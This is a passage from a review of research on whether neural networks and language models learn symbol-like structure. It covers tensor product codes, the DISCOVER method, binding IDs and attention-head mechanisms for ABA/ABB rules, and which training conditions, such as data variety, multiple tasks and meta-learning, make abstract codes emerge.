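Smolensky's tensor product builds each combination from two reusable parts. Every filler has a vector *f* and every role has a vector *r*. To bind them, one multiplies each number in *f* by each number in *r*, which gives a grid of numbers written *f* ⊗ *r*. The code for the whole structure is the sum of the grids:

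code = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role be (1, −1). We leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each grid.

| Sentence | Subject grid | Object grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 1; 2, 2 | 3, −3; 1, −1 | 4, −2; 3, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 3; 1, 1 | 1, −1; 2, −2 | 4, 2; 3, −1 |

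The two sums differ, and we can read the fillers back from them. We find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row of its sum by the subject role, adding the products and dividing by 2 (the squared length of the role vector). The top row gives (4 × 1 − 2 × 1)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 × 1 + 1 × 1)/2 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is "cats". The same steps with the object role give (3, 1), or "dogs". This works because the two role vectors are at right angles, so multiplying by one and adding the products cancels the other's filler.

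Smolensky proposed this as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper that Smolensky co-wrote, asked whether ordinary networks learn such codes without anyone designing them in. A trained network is unlikely to arrange its numbers in a tidy grid, so they allowed for a code of the form

code = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

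where W rotates, stretches and flattens the grid into a vector, and b shifts it.

Few codes have this form. If a network encodes lists of letters by their position from the left, for example, its vectors must satisfy

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z)

because subtracting one short list and adding the other replaces Q with V in first place and leaves everything else alone. A network that stored each list in its own arbitrary way would almost never pass this test.

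### Replacing a network's codes with an equation

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. It has three steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of roles, such as "first letter" and "second letter".
2. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's vectors are as close as possible to the network's own.
3. They give the rest of the network the equation's vectors in place of its own, using new inputs, and count how often the whole output is still correct.

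They first trained small networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, with ten networks for each combination of design and task. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the networks still gave the right output more than 99 per cent of the time on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and 97.3 per cent of the time in the other.

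These successes are more informative because the method can fail. When every letter had the same role, the equation worked badly for all three tasks, though it worked well for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. Roles based on a letter's neighbours did worse than roles based on its position, even though the 729 neighbour roles gave the equation many more numbers to adjust than the 21 position roles did.

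McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A language model has a separate vector for each token at each layer, and the researchers used the vectors at the full stop, the first place where a model could store the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the model's vector at the full stop, then gave the decoder the equation's vector instead. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder always reconstructed the sentence correctly from the equation's vector. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order worked much better than grammatical roles.

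For these more varied sentences, the decoder often did better with the equation's vectors than with the model's own vectors, which it had trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy was 96 per cent with the equation's vectors and 71 per cent with the model's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a noisy version of the structure and that the equation gives a clean version. But the equation uses the actual words and their positions, so it can restore details that the model's vector has lost.

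Since the decoder was a separate network, these results don't show that language models use the structure themselves. McCoy and colleagues therefore had GPT-OSS do arithmetic, solve syllogisms, predict the output of short programs and rewrite sentences in three ways. At every layer, they replaced its vectors for the varying parts of the input, then let it answer. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of x", and each token's vector had to include the earlier tokens as well as its own. When the replacement vectors used these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks.

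### Moving a word to another role

If the code is a sum of parts, it should be possible to change one part without changing the others. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They would subtract the equation's vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add its vector for "clever" as the object's adjective. The model should then behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

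The measured edits moved modifiers the other way, from the object to the subject, while GPT-OSS was putting sentences into the present tense. The model gave the output for the altered sentence 98 per cent of the time for adjectives, 96 per cent for relative clauses and 89 per cent for prepositional phrases. Other edits changed a filler. For example, when GPT-OSS was working out −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change its answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3 per cent.

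These results weaken Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' objection that elements don't keep their identity inside a combined vector. No element has its own place in the vector, and each edit changes every number, but the researchers could still take out one element and put it in a different role. Being able to do that is much of what makes a representation discrete.

GPT-OSS spreads information about roles more widely than information about fillers. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the target word's vectors, they could replace one filler with another almost as reliably as before. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well, because other words' vectors also reflected its old role.

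A flexible enough equation could still represent cats-as-subject and cats-as-object as unrelated items. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues refitted the equation without certain pairs of role and filler, then tested it on those pairs. For example, they might fit it only to lists without C in third place, then test it on lists with C there. If the network stored each pair separately, the equation's predictions would be no better than matching the fillers in the withheld pairs to roles at random, which for three fillers is right one time in six. The equation did much better than this for all seven language models, for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks (arithmetic was the exception), and for all but one combination of design and task among the small networks.

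The networks had already encountered these pairs, which were new only to the equation. Similarly, the monkeys already knew the conditions used to test Bernardi and colleagues' decoders. The results show that the networks encode familiar combinations systematically, but not that a network could handle a combination missing from its training. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks often fail such tests, and suggest that networks may form systematic codes only for the combinations they have encountered.

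### One rule for any words

DISCOVER describes how a network stores a structure but not how it computes with it. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) traced the computation for a very simple rule, in which the third item of a sequence repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB).

Marcus and colleagues used these patterns in 1999 to test seven-month-old infants. The infants heard many sequences that followed one pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and then heard new syllables in both patterns. They paid more attention to the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus and colleagues argued that the infants had learned a rule about variables, since associations between particular syllables couldn't have helped them tell the patterns apart in new syllables.

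Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, two complete examples and an unfinished one, all made of random words. A prompt might read:

- lamp, river, lamp
- cloud, fork, cloud
- stone, green, …

The answer is "stone", and the model completed such sequences correctly 95 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three steps, each carried out by different attention heads:

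1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work at the last word of each complete example. They compare it with the words before it and give most weight to the one that matches. They then pass on where the match was, with little information about which word it was. The final "lamp" becomes something like "repeat of the first item", or the variable A.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They collect the variables from the ends of the complete examples and predict that the next variable will also be A.
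3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "stone".

To test the first two steps, Yang and colleagues used activation patching with a second prompt that follows the ABB rule:

- river, lamp, lamp
- fork, cloud, cloud
- green, stone, …

The answer to this prompt is also "stone", and the complete examples again end in "lamp" and "cloud". The only difference is that those words now repeat the second item. Suppose a researcher copies the activity at those words from this prompt into the first one. If the activity encodes only the words, the answer should stay the same. If it encodes the variable, the model should now apply the ABB rule to "stone, green" and answer "green". Because "green" is the wrong answer to both original prompts, a patch that makes it more likely can't be working by copying the other prompt's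 answer.

The patches had this effect in early layers at the last word of each complete example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and swapped the two words in the unfinished example. Patching then affected the answer mainly in later layers, at the end of the prompt. In each case, a fairly small number of heads accounted for the effect.

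For each type, the ten heads with the largest effects also attended to the expected words. The symbol abstraction heads, for instance, attended from the third word of an example to the first under the ABA rule and to the second under the ABB rule. The expected pattern for each of the three types appeared in both ABA and ABB prompts.

Yang and colleagues next compared the heads' outputs across prompts in which the words and the variables changed independently. The outputs of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were similar mainly when the variable was the same, while those of retrieval heads were similar when the word was the same. But the first two types also kept some information about the particular words, so their variables were not fully abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a problem's content can affect how well a language model reasons about it.

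Finally, they removed heads of each type one by one, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they removed the heads in the same layers with the smallest effects, they had to remove nearly all of them to lower the probability as much. The model needs these heads for the task, though it may need them for many other tasks too. Retrieval heads could be useful whenever the model has to copy a word from its prompt.

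The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Heads' scores for symbolic and ordinary induction were only weakly correlated, at 0.13. But the symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.82 with a measure of how much each head contributes to *function vectors*, which earlier research found to carry information about a task from the examples in a prompt. The middle step may therefore be a new description of a known mechanism.

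It is also unclear whether the variables are more than positions. In both patterns, A is always the first item and B the second, so a head that passes on "first" or "second" would produce all of these results. A test to distinguish roles from positions would need a role that can change position. For example, the last word could repeat whichever earlier word names an animal, as in "lamp, horse, horse", then "goat, fork, goat", then "stone, duck, …". If the same heads led the model to answer "duck", they would be tracking a role that doesn't depend on position.

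### Tags that link a name to a fact

Language models also must track which facts belong to whom. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked where each person lived. They found that a model marks Alice and France with one tag, which they call a *binding ID*, and Bob and Thailand with another. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

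The tags are vectors that the model adds to its representations of the names and countries:

vector at "France" = code for France + country tag 1

vector at "Bob" = code for Bob + name tag 2

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over 500 samples, and used it to swap the tags of the two countries. Before the swap, a version of LLaMA with 30 billion weights answered at least 99 per cent of the questions correctly. Afterwards, it gave the original answer at most 3 per cent of the time, because it now linked Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. When they swapped both sets of tags, each name matched its original country again and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Adding random vectors of the same size made almost no difference.

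The tags work because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each word, so each tag stays with the word it marks. If the model added all four tagged vectors together, the total would be the same whichever country went with Alice. A tensor product solves this binding problem because it preserves the pairings even in a sum. A model needs something more like that when it packs a whole sentence into the vector at a full stop.

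The tags are fairly abstract. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from texts about three people and their countries, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33 per cent). They then added tags taken from other tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the original task. Tags from a task with longer answers, which came from biographies, raised it to only 47 per cent. They also found a question-answering task in which the model didn't use the tags.

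Later work suggests that tags are only part of the mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that looking up a fact by its place in the order becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list. The models also use the words themselves, and can find a country through the name paired with it or through a pointer directly to the country. A model may therefore answer correctly without separating roles from fillers as cleanly as the experiments with two or three people suggest.

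### Inferring a hidden rule

The monkeys in Bernardi and colleagues' experiment had to work out from one mistake that all the rules had changed. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave people and language models a text version of this kind of task. Each trial shows one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and the correct response is either "left" or "right". Occasionally, the correct responses for all four words reverse without warning.

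Zeng and Wang tested 11 versions of Llama and Qwen, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first new word after the one that revealed the switch. Only 16.2 per cent of the models' sessions met this standard, a much smaller share than for people. In those sessions, the models' accuracy was near zero on the first trial after a switch and about 80 per cent on the second. The size of this jump is not independent evidence of inference, because they selected the sessions by accuracy on that second trial.

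They then applied the measures from the brain studies to the models' activity. CCGP for context, measured across different words, averaged 0.85 in sessions with inference and 0.75 in sessions without. The parallelism score was also higher with inference, at 0.50 versus 0.41. The models encoded word identity equally well in both types of session, so the difference was specific to context. It was clearest in the later layers. Model size may explain some of this difference, since larger models showed inference more often and also tended to represent context better.

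Zeng and Wang also changed the geometry by training the models to make each difference, such as that between the two contexts, point in the same direction whatever the response and outcome. This training didn't include predicting the correct responses. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent, and accuracy on the first new word after an error rose from 45 to 63 per cent. Applying the same training only to the early layers had little effect.

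This is better evidence that the geometry matters than a correlation would be, but the training used labels for the two contexts, so it may also have taught the models to notice the context, as well as to encode it consistently. Training other models to tell the contexts apart without making the directions parallel could separate these effects. When Zeng and Wang trained models to predict sequences from the task itself, with no instruction about geometry, the share of sessions with inference rose further, to 76.1 per cent, and both CCGP and parallelism increased.

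### When does a network implement an algorithm?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) hold that a network implements an algorithm only if it gives the same answers and responds to internal changes in the way the algorithm would. They call this relation *causal abstraction*. Matching the answers alone isn't enough, since a table of memorised answers could do that.

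Chimpanzees and baboons learned relational matching, which requires deciding whether two pairs show the same relation. An algorithm could do this by recording whether the items in the first pair are the same, doing the same for the second pair, and answering "yes" if the two records agree. Given two cups and two locks, it answers "yes". It also answers "yes" given a cup and a spoon, then a shoe and a brush, because the items within each pair differ.

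Now suppose a researcher runs a network on both problems and copies the activity that is supposed to record the first pair from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, the equivalent change would leave one record reading "different" and the other reading "same", so the answer would become "no". If the network also switches to "no", although its answer in both original runs was "yes", then it responded as the algorithm would. In general, the network implements the algorithm if

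translation(network after a change) = algorithm after the matching change

for every change that the translation covers. The translation is a rule that turns the network's activity into values of the algorithm's variables.

Researchers usually accept an approximate match between the network and the algorithm. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures the match by the share of such swaps after which both give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on the internal workings of large language models as a search for approximate matches like these.

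The result depends on which translations researchers allow. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier trained a network on the matching task and found no group of units that corresponded to either record. The network had spread each record over many units, so they found the algorithm only after rotating the space of the units' activity. A rotation is a modest change, but a sufficiently complicated translation could itself perform the computation that researchers then credit to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) showed that, without limits on the translation, researchers can match almost any network to any algorithm, even a language model with random weights. DISCOVER is much less exposed to this problem because its equation is restricted.

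By this standard, Yang and colleagues come closest to showing an algorithm. They name three steps, and their patches test what each one should do. But they report only how far a patch shifted the model's preference between two answers, averaged over 20 prompts, and not how often the model gave the predicted answer, so it is hard to say how much of the model's behaviour the three steps explain. McCoy and colleagues do report how often their edits succeeded, but they make no claim about the steps by which a network produces or uses its codes. They have evidence for a symbolic data structure, which a non-symbolic program could also use.

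The researchers also chose the roles. McCoy and colleagues point out that an equation with detailed roles can fit a network that uses simpler ones, because the extra detail can go unused. A good fit therefore shows that the network has some structure of this kind, but not exactly which roles it uses. For GPT-OSS, the researchers assigned the roles with their own procedures for analysing each type of problem, which they could do because they knew the structure of every sentence and program in advance. Nobody has a complete list of roles to try for ordinary conversation.

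The edits to GPT-OSS succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time on average, so about one in ten failed. McCoy and colleagues take these failures as a sign that networks are only approximately symbolic. That would put networks between the two options Fodor and Pylyshyn offered, which were to do without symbols or to fully implement a symbol system. But the edits could also have failed because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or because the equation didn't fit perfectly, so the failures alone don't show how much of the imprecision is in the network.

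Geiger and colleagues raise a related problem about what counts as a mistake. Suppose a network follows the matching algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different shapes as the same. We could say that the network represents that pair wrongly, or we could write the exception into the algorithm. The algorithm would then fit the network perfectly, and the network would no longer count as making a mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may still be better if it is more useful for prediction. If the network also goes wrong on similar pairs, the algorithm with one exception will fail to predict those errors, even though it fit the first set of tests perfectly.

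## What makes abstract structure emerge during training?

GPT-OSS and Llama came to represent roles separately from fillers during training, though nobody designed them to. To find the cause, researchers have trained small networks from scratch and changed one factor at a time: the number of tasks, the variety of the data, the network's design, or how much practice it gets at combining familiar parts. The variety of the data has the best support so far, and the network's design seems to affect the speed of learning more than the outcome. Language models are harder to explain because people who already used symbols wrote nearly everything the models learn from.

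### Many tasks on the same inputs

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) started with inputs that vary in five ways, as berries might vary in colour and shape. One network scrambled these five variables into a code with nearly 200 dimensions, like the scattered brain in the earlier table. A decoder fitted to this code on half of a variable's range did much worse on the other half. A second network received the scrambled code and learned several yes-or-no tasks, each based on a random weighted sum of the five variables. Johnston and Fusi then examined this second network's last layer before the output.

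After the network had trained on one task, the activity in that layer had collapsed onto a single line that encoded little besides the answer. When the network had trained on eight tasks, a decoder that learned a new classification from half of the inputs was more than 90 per cent accurate on the other half. With nine tasks, a decoder fitted to one half could also estimate a variable's actual value in the other half (*r*² above 0.8), although the network had received only yes-or-no feedback.

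The reason lies in what the tasks have in common. In a simplified version of the network, training reduces

error = ½ Σ (correct answer − weighted sum of the layer's activity)²

where Σ adds up the tasks. A hundred questions about weighted sums of five variables still depend on only five numbers, so the answers vary mostly along five directions. Johnston and Fusi show that training strengthens a part of the activity with about as many dimensions as the answers have. This is the smaller of the number of tasks and the number of variables. With one task, the network can drop almost everything. Once there are more tasks than variables, extra tasks add no new directions, and the cheapest solution is to represent the five variables once and let every task read from them.

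If the tasks have no shared structure, this pressure disappears. Johnston and Fusi divided the range of each of the five variables into two or three parts, giving 32 or 243 compartments of input space, and randomly assigned each compartment to "yes" or "no". Knowing the answer to one task helps little in predicting the answer to another, so every new task needs its own dimension. Networks trained only on these tasks did not recover the variables.

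But networks that learned 15 tasks based on the variables kept a strongly abstract code even while learning more than 45 random ones. The tasks with shared structure produced a common code, and each random task added a small distortion to it. The resulting code resembles the bent grid and suggests one way the monkeys' brains could have come to combine high CCGP with high shattering dimensionality.

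### How the code forms

Johnston and Fusi compared networks after training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out the whole course of learning for a simpler case, with two yes-or-no features such as colour and shape. Their measure of abstraction, α, is the parallelism score from the brain studies. It depends on a ratio ν, the strength of the exclusive-or part of the code divided by the strength of the part for the feature itself:

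α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

In the bent grid, a change of colour moves the first neuron by 6. It also moves the third neuron by 3, in a direction that depends on shape. Strength is proportional to the square of the movement, so ν is 9/36, or 0.25, and α is 0.6, as before.

They first solved a *linear* network, in which each unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged. With one layer between input and output, abstraction ends up at

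α = (1 − √(ν_input × ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input × ν_target))

where the target is the output that the network is trained to give. If the targets report colour and shape separately, they have no exclusive-or part, ν_target is 0 and α reaches 1, however tangled the inputs are. If the inputs are scattered (ν_input = 1) and the targets are slightly impure (ν_target = 1/9), α ends at 0.5. Extra layers help when the targets are more abstract than the inputs. In this example, three layers between input and output give 0.68 and nine give 0.76.

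The starting weights affect how α changes during training but not its final value. In typical conditions, a network that starts with very small weights rises almost to α = 1, stays there for a long time and then declines to its final value. One that starts with large weights never rises much above the final value. Two networks trained on the same data could therefore look very different after the same number of training steps.

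In most networks, each unit adds up its inputs and then applies a fixed function called a *nonlinearity*. ReLU, a common choice, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone, while S-shaped functions flatten large values, both positive and negative. Yang, Saxe and Latham found that networks with an S-shaped function behave much like linear ones. With ReLU, the inputs matter more and the targets less. If the exclusive-or part of the inputs is stronger than the part for the feature, even perfectly clean targets don't guarantee α = 1. In the extreme case α approaches −1, so a change of colour moves the activity in opposite directions for squares and circles. This could explain an earlier observation that S-shaped functions often produce more abstract codes than ReLU.

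They also proved that, in very wide networks, applying either kind of function never makes a code more abstract and generally makes it less so. To test this in Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, they switched off the nonlinearity in the feed-forward part just before the vectors they measured. They looked at 18 differences between languages, such as the one between English words and their Spanish translations. For all 18, the direction of the difference became more consistent across word pairs. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, though the average gain was only about one percentage point.

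The exact solutions assume that the output weights are always at their best values and that the data are highly symmetrical. Small image-recognition networks that don't meet these assumptions still became more abstract with depth and with smaller starting weights, so the theory seems right about the direction of these effects, though perhaps not their size. The theory also gives a reason to expect imperfect codes in language models, because text rarely has a single correct next word. This makes the targets noisy, so the models have to rely more on structure in their inputs.

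### Varied data

In the ABA/ABB task from the previous section, a language model completes a sequence by working out whether its third item repeats the first or the second. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers only on this task to find out which conditions produce the mechanism that Yang, Campbell and colleagues had found in Llama. Each prompt had one complete sequence and the first two tokens of another, such as "lamp, river, lamp, stone, green", and the network had to give the next token ("stone"). The tokens were chosen at random for each prompt.

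Their main measure is the *flip rate*. They average the network's activity at the third token over many ABA prompts, do the same for ABB prompts, and then change the activity on a new ABA prompt:

new activity = old activity − ABA average + ABB average

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network now gives exactly the answer the other rule would give. Because the averages come from many different tokens, they hold little information about any particular one. A high flip rate therefore means that the network represents the rule independently of the tokens and uses that representation to produce its answer.

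Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways. They measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy.

| What varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Rules (100 tokens) | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Tokens tied to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

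The first row is the least informative, because networks with few examples memorised them and failed on new prompts. In the third row, the ten rules were patterns of five tokens instead of three, so the longer examples may have contributed to the rise. The other two rows are more interesting because networks with low flip rates could still complete new prompts correctly.

The number of possible examples may explain how. With 50 tokens, there are 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible complete examples, so each appears about 400 times in two million training prompts, and the network could learn separately which rule each one follows. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million possible examples, and the same number of prompts covers only about 1 per cent of them. The network can handle the rest by comparing the third token with the first two, but not by learning examples individually.

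The fourth row shows a different shortcut. During training, Li and Webb used some tokens only in role A and others only in role B. If "lamp" is always an A, a network can identify the rule as ABA from "lamp" in third place alone. This works as long as the tokens keep their roles. In the *reversed-role test*, the two groups of tokens swap roles. A prompt might be "fork, lamp, lamp", which follows the rule ABB, but the shortcut still gives ABA.

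Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, each tied to a role, did almost perfectly on ordinary new prompts but failed the reversed test. Networks with 10,000 tokens passed it, even when every token had been tied to a role in training. Memorising a separate role for each of 10,000 tokens is probably harder than learning to compare three tokens. An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown the difference between the two networks.

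Low variety delayed the mechanism but did not always prevent it. When Li and Webb kept training the 50- and 100-token networks long after their accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply. This resembles *grokking*, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly begins to handle new cases after much more training. But these networks could already handle new prompts, so the late change was in how they did it.

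A smaller network skipped the first phase. On 50 tokens, the standard 86-million-weight network had a flip rate of 0 when it reached 95 per cent accuracy. The mechanism appeared only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A network with about half a million weights took longer to become accurate, but by then its flip rate was 96 per cent. Li and Webb think this network was too small to learn the statistical solution.

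They found a similar pattern in a second task, in which a network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". They swapped the tags that link a name to its attribute, which are like the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found. The swap flipped the network's answer 23 per cent of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens, and at or near 100 per cent of the time with every larger vocabulary. The rate fell from 100 to 44 per cent when each token served only as a name or only as an attribute.

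The small transformers reproduced only the first stage of the mechanism in large models. Three attention heads in an early layer detected whether the third token repeated the first or the second, as the symbol abstraction heads in Llama do. But Li and Webb found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the network stored the two tokens of the unfinished example along different directions and rotated them according to the rule, so that the correct token lined up with the output. They suspect that the later stages need a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. Their results therefore explain how a network learns to recognise a rule much better than how a large model applies one.

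### Is the design of the network responsible?

The mechanism still emerged when Li and Webb removed, in turn, three features of transformers that seem suited to producing it. They used a vocabulary of 10,000. Transformers normally apply the same feed-forward weights at every position, but the flip rate stayed at 100 per cent when each position had its own. It also stayed at 100 per cent when the network had to use the same vectors for comparing tokens and for copying them, which attention normally keeps separate. When a small learned network replaced attention's usual direct comparison of tokens, the flip rate averaged about 90 per cent.

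They then removed attention. A plain feed-forward network received the five tokens as one long list of numbers, with no built-in operation for comparing positions. It reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs. Like the transformer, it failed the reversed-role test when the vocabulary was small and tokens were tied to roles. Since two very different designs succeed and fail on the same data, the data explain the results better than the architecture does. The transformer learned faster, needing about 20,000 training steps compared with about 40,000 for the plain network.

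Li and Webb have shown that attention is unnecessary for a small, fixed problem, but they have not shown that design is irrelevant to a system that reads whole documents. The plain network's design still gave "lamp" the same starting vector in every position, because it looked up each token in a single table. The network also handled only short inputs of fixed length, whereas a transformer can apply the same operation anywhere in a long text. Nobody yet knows how the plain network carries out the rule internally.

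Other researchers have tried building the useful constraint in. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, review networks that can pass on information about how inputs relate but not about the inputs themselves. They call this restriction the *relational bottleneck*. Suppose the only thing that reaches the later layers is a list of which items match:

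- "lamp, river, lamp" becomes: first and third match
- "cloud, fork, cloud" becomes: first and third match

The later layers can't tell the two sequences apart, so whatever they learn from one applies at once to the other.

*Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (2023) puts this into a transformer, using a module called the Abstractor. Its attention heads compare the items but pass on learned vectors that don't depend on them, so the output describes the pattern of matches without the items' own features. Networks with this module learned both purely relational tasks and more general ones from fewer examples. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the same restriction can also lead a network to represent separate features, such as colour and size, along separate dimensions.

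Li and Webb describe the symbol abstraction heads as an Abstractor that develops on its own during training, which reconciles the two lines of work fairly well. A built-in bottleneck spares the network from having to learn that the items' identities don't matter, so it needs less data. Varied data encourage a network without a bottleneck to learn this. Their half-million-weight network suggests that limited capacity can have a similar effect, because it leaves less room to store details. But they compared only two sizes on one task and did not measure how much information either network kept, so this is weak evidence that compression itself causes abstraction.

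### Practice at combining parts

Training data can contain many different tokens without much variety in how they combine. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the network sees "jump" only on its own during training, but sees other verbs in many combinations. It then has to translate commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". Networks of the time did very badly. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reports an error rate of 99.27 per cent for a standard transformer trained in the ordinary way.

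The reversed-role test helps explain the failure. In the training data, "jump" never occurs with "twice", so a network can fit every example by treating "jump" as a word that always stands alone.

Lake and Baroni kept the transformer but changed how it was trained. Their method, *meta-learning for compositionality*, trains a network on a long series of small problems called episodes. For one set of experiments, they generated 100,000 episodes, each with its own invented language. In each episode, the network received some example phrases with their meanings and had to interpret new phrases in the same language. In one such language, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue circle, "fep" means "three times" and "kiki" reverses the order of what surrounds it. So "dax fep" means three red circles, and "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle followed by a red one. Because the words mean something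 else in the next episode, memorising them doesn't help, and the network has to learn how to work out meanings and combine them.

Lake and Baroni gave the same language to 25 people, who answered as the grammar required 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 82.4 per cent for the trained network. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as giving every word exactly one circle, but Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into the training episodes at about the rate people make them. Its success on new combinations is more convincing, because a network trained only to copy answers from its examples matched people's responses very poorly.

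When Lake and Baroni changed the meanings of the existing words in SCAN from episode to episode, the network's error rate on "jump" fell from 99.27 to 0.22 per cent. But it still failed completely when it had to produce longer sequences of actions than it had practised. On a second test, which involves converting English sentences to logical form, it failed on all three types that involve new and more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when the new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if the phrases are new. Practice changed which cases are familiar to the network but did not make it more systematic on unfamiliar ones.

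Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, tested how much practising the parts of a task helps. Their task combines three rules, one about logic, one about what to attend to and one about which finger to use, as in "if both are red, press with the left index finger". There are four rules of each type, which makes 64 combinations. People who had practised four combinations scored 88 per cent on those and 84 per cent on the other 60.

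Small feed-forward networks received different preparation before facing the 64 combinations for the first time. Chance was 25 per cent.

| Preparation | Accuracy on first meeting |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Single rules | 32% |
| Pairs of rules | 71% |
| Single rules and pairs | 92% |

Knowing the parts alone helped the networks little. They improved much more once they had practised combining two parts, a skill that Lake and Baroni's episodes also trained.

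Preparation also raised the parallelism score, and the score and accuracy rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that the parallel codes directly helped the networks generalise. The differences between kinds of preparation fit this conclusion less well. Preparation with single rules raised the score significantly but hardly improved accuracy, and adding single rules to pairs improved accuracy by 21 points without significantly raising the score. Parallel codes may be necessary here, but a network must also learn to use them.

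Training on many combinations could replace preparation. Without preparation, a network trained on 60 of the 64 combinations scored 96 per cent on the remaining four, though it needed up to 4.2 times as many examples in total. When it trained on only four combinations, it scored 29 per cent on the rest. This agrees with Li and Webb's results. A network learns to treat a part as separable if it trains on that part in enough different combinations, and well-chosen practice speeds up this learning.

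### Structure that was already in the data

In all of these experiments, researchers generated the training data from a few variables, a rule or a grammar, and the networks recovered that structure. But networks that learned only Johnston and Fusi's random tasks had no common structure to recover and developed none.

Language models are in a similar position because, as Griffiths and colleagues point out, they learn from text and code that symbolic systems produced. Developers also use symbolic programs to check a model's reasoning during later training. Griffiths and colleagues think this training is critical to the models' human-like behaviour. When researchers say that symbolic mechanisms "emerge" in a language model, they can fairly mean that nobody built those mechanisms into the network. But generations of speakers, programmers and mathematicians had already put the structure into the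 text.

That doesn't make the result trivial, because text doesn't contain role vectors or attention heads. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies also show that a network trained on data generated by a perfect rule can learn a solution that doesn't use the rule, at least for a while. Symbolic data make a symbolic solution possible, but whether a network finds it depends on other conditions, such as variety.

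Griffiths and colleagues use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the process it uses to solve it. They argue that grammar and logic may describe the problem very well for both people and language models, while the process in both only approximates grammar and logic.

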